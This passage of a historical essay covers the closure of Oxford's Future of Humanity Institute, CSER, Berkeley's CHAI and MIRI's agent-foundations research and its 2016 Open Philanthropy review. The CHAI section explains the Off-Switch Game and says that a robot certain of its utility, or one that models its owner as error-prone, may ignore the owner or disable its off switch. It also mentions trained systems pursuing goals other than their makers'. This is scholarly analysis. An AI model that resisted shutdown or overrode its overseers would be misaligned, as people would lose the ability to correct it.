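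In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. The closing statement on FHI's website gives no reason for the freeze, and former staff believed the faculty meant to stifle the institute. Oxford's ordinary procedures were also an obstacle. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave. He was offered philanthropic money to extend the forecasts worldwide and warn of a second wave, but the expansion never happened because the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he wanted to hire outside software engineers.

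A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because its contracts were short. Dismissing people at Oxford is nearly impossible, so FHI hired them for two or three years at a time and offered extensions to only about 30%. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant that most of the staff would be gone within three years of the last hire, even if the faculty dismissed no one. By June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size. Sandberg admits in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

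FHI's attempts to improve matters tended to backfire. It asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff say this went down badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating poorly and putting his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought it was well meant but estimated that it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

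In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, because he had learned that Torres was about to publish it. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the email. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

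By then FHI's senior staff had considered appointing a chief executive to manage it under Bostrom's intellectual direction, joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. They did none of these things, partly because they valued the connection with Oxford. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who had come about his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

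### Whose fault was it?

Oxford has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told Cherwell that it had been a "difficult decision" and thanked FHI's researchers for an important contribution. The university sent Ough a similar statement, adding only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

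The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email came to light. It may have made FHI harder to defend in 2023, whatever the university said. FHI's own explanation, in Sandberg's words, was "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". This fits the dates better, but leaves out how FHI behaved. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI in its middle years, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting him once a month, and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right process or told the right person.

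The Global Priorities Institute is also evidence that the faculty was not purely hostile. It studied similarly large questions in the same faculty and outlasted FHI, and Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, so the subject itself was evidently acceptable. Most likely, FHI outgrew an arrangement that depended on goodwill and had done too little to earn that goodwill. But the faculty has never explained the freeze, and its reasons might change this explanation.

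Sandberg accepts part of the blame, saying FHI should have invested more in university politics and in its relationship with the faculty. He says it misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and needed friendly insiders to help it communicate. He also thinks it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long and "somewhat failed" to add structure as it grew. In his personal essay, he adds that the staff had come to share one model of the future and needed more people to challenge it. Bostrom wishes he had shut FHI down himself in 2019 or 2020.

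### Cambridge: many risks and a degree course

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge is the centre most closely related to FHI. According to CSER (2021), it grew out of a conversation about global catastrophes between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011. They founded the centre with the astrophysicist Martin Rees in 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from FHI to become its first executive director.

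CSER's agenda is broader than FHI's became. It covers biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The argument for combining them is that different disasters can do the same kind of damage, so one measure may protect against several. CSER's director, S. M. Amadae, points out in Feder's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that a volcanic eruption, a changing climate and a nuclear winter could all cause food shortages. This combined approach is close to what Cremer wanted from FHI. Only part of CSER's output bears on AI, so counting all of it as AI safety research would exaggerate the amount of such research.

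CSER and FHI shared some funders. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2024, Open Philanthropy funded a CSER researcher to work on testing AI agents on real-world tasks.

Much of CSER's output is advice and training. Its researchers have worked inside government agencies, helping officials with arms control and online regulation, and one developed a bond index to help large investors avoid industries such as fossil fuels or AI. CSER has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders. Amadae told Feder it was "eye-opening" how easily the players could be persuaded to buy more types of weapons. This anecdote is better evidence about the players than about whether the exercise changed them.

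In 2025 CSER started a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class of about 30 students from 14 countries graduated in July 2026, and CSER plans to admit its first PhD students in autumn 2027. FHI funded doctoral students and trained young researchers but never offered its own degree. A degree probably makes a centre harder to close, because students are enrolled in it and the university already knows how to value teaching.

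### Berkeley: one technical problem

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, is more specialised than either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched it in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which gave roughly $11 million more in 2021. Russell gave the main lecture at an FHI conference on the philosophy of AI in 2013.

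Russell's centre proposed building machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. This was a response to the danger that Karnofsky saw in a machine that maximises a fixed utility function. The machine and the person play an "assistance game", in which both score points when the person gets what they want. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it by watching and asking.

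*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, shows why this might help. A robot can take an action worth U to its owner, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the owner decide. If the owner allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average, which is never less than the larger of E[U] and 0. If the robot assigns equal probability to U being 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

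The result depends on its assumptions. A robot with no uncertainty about U gains nothing by waiting, and one whose model of its owner includes frequent mistakes may do better to ignore the owner. The proof also doesn't show how to build such a robot out of a large neural network. AI companies have mostly trained their models with human feedback and related methods, without setting up the full game, so the centre's main idea has had limited direct use.

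The centre's success has been more visible in the careers of its researchers. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Dragan, a Berkeley professor, went on to lead AI safety work at Google DeepMind. Russell explained the approach to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He also became president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

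Berkeley's arrangement avoids one of FHI's difficulties. A paper on assistance games can go to a leading machine learning conference, where it counts towards a computer science student's degree and a professor's reputation. A philosophy faculty had no such reason to value FHI's forecasts of COVID-19 or its studies of reinsurance. But Berkeley's arrangement also narrows the research agenda, since students and professors have good reason to choose problems that reviewers will recognise.

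### What a university offers and what it costs

Students are the most obvious benefit. They are talented, they stay for several years, and many later take what they have learned to companies and governments. A university's name also makes people more willing to consider a strange subject. A chapter on the ethics of AI that Bostrom wrote with Yudkowsky, who had never been to university, appeared in a Cambridge handbook. FHI's researchers also began to publish at AI conferences because practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science, and Sandberg thinks publishing there helped make the field credible. Oxford's name presumably helped FHI get invited to parliament too, though nobody can say how many of those invitations an independent FHI would have received.

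University rules hinder these centres mainly in hiring. FHI had to fit its staff into Oxford's pay scales, and members of the philosophy faculty sat on its appointment panels. Hiring a senior researcher from another discipline was almost impossible, even though the institute existed to combine disciplines. The faculty's preference for conventional academic careers also kept out good candidates, including some from under-represented groups. Such rules would be a nuisance to any research group, but they are worse for one that thinks it may have only a few years to influence a technology or a few weeks to forecast a pandemic.

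The best available comparison is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI and left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became one of the leading organisations in its field while FHI was losing staff. Leaving early was better than staying under a freeze, but starting outside Oxford may not have been better still, because by 2021 Dafoe's team had had four years to build a reputation with the help of Oxford's name, students and visitors.

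## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematics and the 2016 review of its papers

In 2013, the year after Karnofsky's critique, the Singularity Institute became MIRI and made mathematics its main work. Its research agenda, which dates from 2014 according to MIRI's own list of papers, covers agent foundations, mathematical research on how an idealised reasoning agent should form beliefs and make decisions. Donors who had complained that the institute produced little technical work now had papers to look at, but very few people could judge their quality. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, tried to assess it.

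### Three gaps in the theory of reasoning

Probability theory explains how to bet on things nobody has observed yet, such as a hidden coin toss. It is much less help with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things a person could work out but hasn't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. Anyone with limited time would rather say the claim is about 10% likely.

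Reflective reasoning is reasoning about a reasoner like oneself. For example, an operating system might be allowed to rewrite its own code but never to overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, it looks for a proof that the new version will protect the file too. But the new version will approve later versions in the same way, so the old one must prove that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same logic, the old version has to prove that its own logic is reliable, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic of this strength can do that. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar found a partial solution in 2015, using HOL, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. In their scheme, a program with ten layers of trust can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight. The first program can have as many layers as its designers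 like, provided they assume that large enough infinite sets exist.

MIRI illustrates its work on decision theory with two copies of an AI that play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. But the copies run the same program and will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 point each. To reason this way, a program has to work out what would follow if it chose to defect, even when its code makes it cooperate and defecting is logically impossible. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, concludes that a good decision theory needs a way of assigning probabilities to logical claims.

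### Why MIRI put theory before engineering

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time of the review, did not expect advanced AI to run on formal logic. He used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He argued that any generally intelligent system will have to act on conclusions it has no time to check, and that nobody knew how to do this well even in principle, with a computer the size of Jupiter. Practical systems use shortcuts, and a shortcut that approximates a method that doesn't work probably won't work either.

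MIRI therefore looked for places where the best existing theories broke down, rather than working backwards from particular disasters. It hoped that repairing those theories would help with many kinds of failure at once. Soares compared the danger to a choice that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. The choice looked minor at the time, but it was still causing security flaws decades later.

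In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky described how he expected progress to happen. First, people joke that they would like an AI to have an off switch but wouldn't want to be the one holding it. Then somebody recognises a real unsolved problem, somebody solves it for a machine with unlimited computing power, and much later somebody finds a version that works with whatever techniques engineers are using. Yudkowsky thought the surviving ideas would be very simple, so they would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. If he was right, the difficulty of a proof is a poor guide to its value. That would make MIRI's work harder to assess, because an unimportant result can also look simple.

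Partly for strategic reasons, MIRI chose problems that fitted badly into existing fields. It expected universities and companies to do the safety research that suited them. Soares also thought basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first, so that people might build one they understood. In May 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning, but had done very little work on it when Open Philanthropy's reviewers began.

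### Logical induction

The best-known result of the agenda treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. By day n, a theorem prover has produced a finite list Dₙ of proven sentences, and sentences are never removed from it. The reasoner posts prices Pₙ for that day. A trader is a program that reads all the prices so far and places an order, Tₙ, to buy and sell shares at that day's prices.

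Such a trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. To make "possible" exact, Garrabrant and colleagues define a world W as an assignment of true or false to every sentence. PC(Dₙ) is the set of worlds that obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make everything in Dₙ true. The trader exploits the market when the set

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }

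has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the dollar value, in world W, of everything the trader holds after n days, minus what it has paid. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. "Efficient" means that a computer can work out the order for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

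Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before that day. From then on, every share is certain to pay $1. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead and its winnings keep growing, so this market fails the test.

The main theorem is that for any theorem prover there is a computable sequence of prices that passes. Such prices are hard to find because they have to allow for traders whose orders depend on them. The sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" shows the problem. If its price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy, but if its price is 60 cents, it is false and they should sell. The solution is to require every trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another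 must then do neither at some price in between. The price of the example sentence settles at 50 cents.

Other properties are proved by assuming a flaw in the prices and designing a trader to profit from it. If no efficient program can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. If it kept falling to 8 cents, a trader could buy each time and make an average of 2 cents a share, because about one share in ten would pay $1.

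In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list 12 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to meet two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten follow. They also explain how such a reasoner can become confident in claims before they are proved. The mathematician G. H. Hardy could check some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, and came to trust the rest. Similarly, a logical inductor's prices for a series of true claims rise towards $1 even if the proofs get longer much faster than the theorem prover can find them.

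This elegant result answers the open question of whether one computable method could have all these properties without falling into paradox when it reasons about itself. It shows much less about real systems. Nearly all the guarantees concern what happens eventually, so a logical inductor could post absurd prices for its first billion days and still meet the definition. Its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing power and has no way to decide what is worth thinking about. It also has no goals, so the theorem cannot show that a system will have the right ones. Nor does the theorem imply that the probabilities inside a trained neural network behave like a logical inductor's prices. MIRI hoped that engineers would one day design practical systems as approximations to an ideal like this one and so be able to predict their behaviour,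 but the theorem is no evidence that this will happen.

Theorists did take notice of logical induction. In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Aaronson told readers about a "major 130-page paper" on a question they had raised repeatedly. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on logical induction and calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

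### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and he and his colleagues found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI first chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty and one, the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, was about reflection. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the money would pay for more people like them. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, along with Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

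Two of the advisers read each of the four written papers. Eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, also reviewed papers. No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and asked for secrecy, but Christiano and Daniel Dewey heard a presentation and wrote reviews. Dewey, who had been one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer. Finally, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

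The outside reviewers judged whether each paper was new, correct and difficult. The form suggested units for their answers, such as what a graduate student could do in a month. The advisers' main task was to say whether the work would reduce the danger from AI.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best of the three covered in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. The advisers were less enthusiastic. One thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than most safety research, because future systems would probably use logic when it was useful but not fundamentally reason by proving theorems.

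The reviewers of *Inductive Coherence*, a forerunner of logical induction, were less enthusiastic. One outsider pointed out that its method's running time was doubly exponential. A calculation that takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, for example, needs about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. There was also probably no way to tell, after any finite time, how close an answer was to its final value. An adviser added that a system with the property the paper describes might be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it eventually corrected itself. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to make AI systems overestimate how good their options are, but thought it "very possible" that he or she had failed to understand the paper's result.

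*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about predicting the results of computations that may take any length of time to finish. Its reviews were no better. One outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. Another thought the paper's conclusions added very little to existing knowledge.

Open Philanthropy called the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. After talking to its advisers, it compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done considerably more. The comparison covered only five results, chosen partly to represent new staff, so it doesn't measure everything MIRI did with its budget. It also covers only the quantity and difficulty of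 the mathematics, not its importance for AI safety.

The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. They were not entirely neutral. MIRI (2016) notes in its grant announcement that all four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a safety research agenda closely tied to machine learning. But Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI, and Open Philanthropy admitted that this might be because he understood the questions better.

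Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI $500,000 for one year. It thought it could have justified any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. It gave something partly because it was uncertain about its own verdict, too few people were working on the problem, and MIRI had helped explain the problem of AI values as early as 2001. It also wanted to repay MIRI's senior staff for the time the review had taken. Against this, it believed MIRI's undiplomatic communication had sometimes made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

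### MIRI's predictions and its objection

Before the papers went out, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reactions. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers, warning that he hadn't thought about them very hard.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |
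| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Small advance, gaps in proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares had predicted the lukewarm reception broadly correctly, but he was wrong about which paper would do best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. When a reviewer found the gaps in the proof, Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

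MIRI had warned that, even if it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer conversations than they had time for. The warning was reasonable, but almost any researcher could use it to deflect criticism. Soares did not rely on it entirely. He accepted many of the reviewers' points and agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling by itself.

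Soares objected to judging the two papers separately because he had thought of them as one result. The first gives a method for keeping probabilities consistent with logical relationships, so that two claims known to exclude each other never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. The second gives a method for matching probabilities to observed frequencies, as with the digits of π. Both methods are simple, but MIRI was interested in the surprising fact that they did not fit together, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction. Soares would have counted the pair as one entry in the list of five and added *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which is about how agents can sensibly predict one another when each is predicting the others. He put its chance of a good outside review at 40% or more, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other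 selection criteria.

The objection is partly fair. Open Philanthropy was using the papers as samples of MIRI's ability, and Soares thought they were poor samples. Each side was later surprised by how the other had understood the exercise. Even Dewey's 100 hours had not prevented this kind of confusion. Halfway through, he wrote down what he had learned about the agenda, and Soares found that Dewey had understood many points quite differently from how Soares thought he had explained them.

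But MIRI had helped choose the papers, and it had produced only about ten on its technical agendas in the 15 months to March 2016. One critic argued that the process could hardly have been fairer to MIRI, since both Dewey and Christiano had worked with it before. If MIRI could not convince Dewey, it seemed unlikely to convince the rest of the AI field. A few weeks of clearer conversation might have changed some details, but the outside reviewers had mostly understood the papers' claims and still thought those claims were modest.

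### One favourable review and $3.75 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant of $3.75 million to MIRI over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 rate and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had previously rejected. The critic who had defended the first review as fair lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that the next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research.

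Open Philanthropy made the decision largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. It did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the machine learning community generally regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. A lesser reason was that it had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

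Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's work after weighing its advisers' opinions. Earlier in 2017 Dewey had estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build safe AI, and he was ambivalent about paying for more of it. The new review strengthened the case that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant based on one review, and it also cited MIRI's long history in the field and unusual point of view. But these considerations had also applied in 2016, when it granted MIRI $500,000.

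### How much can expert review of single papers show?

The outside reviewers of 2016 never saw logical induction because it was still secret, although by MIRI's own account it was the most important recent result in that year's selection. There is also no sign that the expert who was enthusiastic in 2017 reviewed the earlier papers. The two grants are therefore not good evidence that the experts changed their minds, and they can't measure how often qualified people disagree about the same work. They are better evidence of how much depends on which papers a funder examines.

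The size of the change is still worrying, because MIRI might have received far less if the second reviewer had been ill or busy. A funder that waits for an enthusiast also faces a version of FHI's unilateralist's curse, since the more experts it asks, the more likely it is that at least one will greatly overrate a worthless result. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it asked about logical induction before it found this reviewer.

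There is a better case for giving one glowing review more weight than several lukewarm ones. Suppose a donor thinks MIRI's research is equally likely to be valuable or worthless. If lukewarm reviews are 80% likely for valuable work and 90% likely for worthless work, as MIRI's warning more or less implied, they should lower the donor's estimate of the chance that the research is valuable only from 50% to 47%. An enthusiastic review would then be 20% likely for valuable work and 10% likely for worthless work, so it should raise the estimate to 67%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning favours Open Philanthropy if it would have trusted the reviewer whatever the verdict.

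Reviewers seem to have been most reliable when judging the mathematics itself, which was closest to their ordinary work. One found gaps in a proof that its authors had missed, and others knew of relevant research that MIRI had not cited. They could also say roughly how difficult the mathematics was. They had much less evidence for predicting whether it would matter for machines that did not exist. Both advisers on the paper the reviewers most admired doubted its relevance, so an average score would have hidden the most important disagreement.

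Open Philanthropy could have run a stronger experiment by sending the logical induction paper to several reviewers along with papers from other safety groups, all with the authors' names removed. If a reviewer had found all of them unimpressive, Open Philanthropy would have learned something about the field or about the reviewer's own standards. The 2016 reviewers had no comparison group, although Open Philanthropy needed to know whether MIRI was a better use of money than its other options.

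### The bet on deep learning

As of 2026, the advisers appear to have been right about the technology. The most capable AI systems are large neural networks, which companies build mainly by training them on data and feedback. These systems can write formal proofs for another program to check, but they find the proofs using methods learned in training. This resembles the adviser's description of a reasoner that uses logic when it is useful. No leading company is known to have designed a model around logical induction, but companies have adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper behind that method.

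The advisers' forecast is a little less impressive because they helped to make it come true. Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, one of the companies that built these systems. Even so, the advisers correctly identified which kind of safety research AI developers would be able to use over the next decade.

MIRI hoped to influence which kind of AI came first, but it has not succeeded so far, and it later gave up its research push. But Soares had predicted that systems nobody understood in principle would be very hard to make safe, not that advanced AI would be based on logic. The success of deep learning has made his claim more urgent but has not settled it. Even if he was right, that would not show that agent foundations was the right response. MIRI needed its mathematics to apply to the systems people actually built, and after ten years there is little sign that it does.

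## From undisclosed research to public campaigning at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017 to 2026

Open Philanthropy recommended its $3.75 million grant in 2017 largely because of logical induction, but by then MIRI's leaders had begun to move on to other work. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) explains that senior staff now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) sooner, partly because AI research was attracting more money and talent. MIRI kept the agent foundations agenda going, but started a second programme that relied on programming and experiments, and began recruiting engineers as well as mathematicians.

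The new programme's most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments that each slightly reduce its errors. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) compared gradient descent to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Training might likewise produce a capable system that pursues a different goal from the one its makers trained it for. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent, though not necessarily as fast or efficient, that produced systems engineers could understand and direct from the start. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and hired a prolific Haskell programmer, Edward Kmett.

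Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were muddled about infinity, for example about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". Georg Cantor and others later worked out concepts that a student can now learn in a few weeks. Soares thought that ideas such as "optimisation" were still at the muddled stage.

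### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

Part of the argument was that publishing could be dangerous. Soares thought that a real understanding of how to aim AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones, and that it was very hard to predict which insights would do so. His harmless example was interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to publish a similar insight about AI as widely as possible. His worrying example was probability theory, which was central to the discovery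 of methods for recognising a cat in a photograph, though it can't do this by itself.

Researchers who worried about this had started to avoid whole lines of thought. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, they reported thinking more freely. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that many of them would benefit. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's notes on electromagnetism, hundreds of pages that most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

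MIRI was in a hurry because AGI might be near. But if deep learning was about to produce AGI, there would be little time for anyone to use MIRI's theories to speed it up, so secrecy would offer little protection. Soares recognised this tension but favoured the policy anyway, because people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left and he did not want a plan that was safe only if AGI came soon.

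He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less scientific feedback and have fewer chances to try out possible recruits, and prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether its work was worth supporting. Two years earlier an outside reviewer had found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs, but under the new policy outside reviewers would not normally see such proofs. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote in the announcement that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". She meant this as a defence, but it also shows the difficulty for donors, who had to accept MIRI's unusual view of what counted as progress and then rely on MIRI's own account of whether it was making any.

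Small donors gave less after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, though not necessarily because of it. The 2017 fundraiser raised $2.5 million, including matching funds, from 358 donors (MIRI 2017). The next one, which began within days of the announcement, raised $946,981 from 345 donors. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) credits much of the earlier success to people who had made money in that year's cryptocurrency boom, which had ended by late 2018. MIRI could still raise money from large funders. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020, well over half of the support it announced that year.

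### What former staff said about working in secret

MIRI had become secretive before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017 and contributed to logical induction, describes this in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that runs workshops.) Many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and others were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because a truthful answer might reveal that a secret project existed. An executive was supposed to connect people whose projects were similar. She also says that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive.

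In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a LessWrong discussion of a later post of hers, Taylor wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017. She did not believe that its private research was as good as its earlier public research, but acknowledged that disillusionment might be affecting her judgement. She left in 2017, so she could not have seen most of the private work, and the policy was bound to reduce publications. Soares replied there that many of her claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He answered only the passages that mentioned him.

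*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes how secrecy affected a small theory team that Kwa belonged to in 2022 and 2023, after the 2017 programme had ended. Soares advised the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. He kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because those ideas might help people build more powerful AI. He thought that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

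Team members were free to share their own ideas, but needed Soares's permission to share his. The project's purpose was for them to absorb his way of thinking, so it was hard to say which ideas were whose. They would have needed a long conversation about where each part of an idea came from before telling an outsider, which discouraged them from sharing at all. Late in the project they talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who had worked at MIRI. He pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

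That conversation is the best public evidence that secrecy wasted someone's time. But Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems and the difficulty of communicating with Soares. He thought the team would have done no better without him. A commenter under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* replied that early work on confusing problems is still worthwhile. This supports MIRI's choice of problem but does not explain why the team had to work on it with so little outside criticism.

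### "Largely failed"

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced the end of the push. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. The project had also moved too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might come. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the project, and the rest looked for something new. MIRI estimated that it spent a little over $7.4 million that year, partly on moving people to the countryside during the pandemic.

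MIRI had continued to publish other research, but warned that it was not representative of its research as a whole. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Anyone judging MIRI by these publications would have known almost nothing about its largest project, including that it was going badly.

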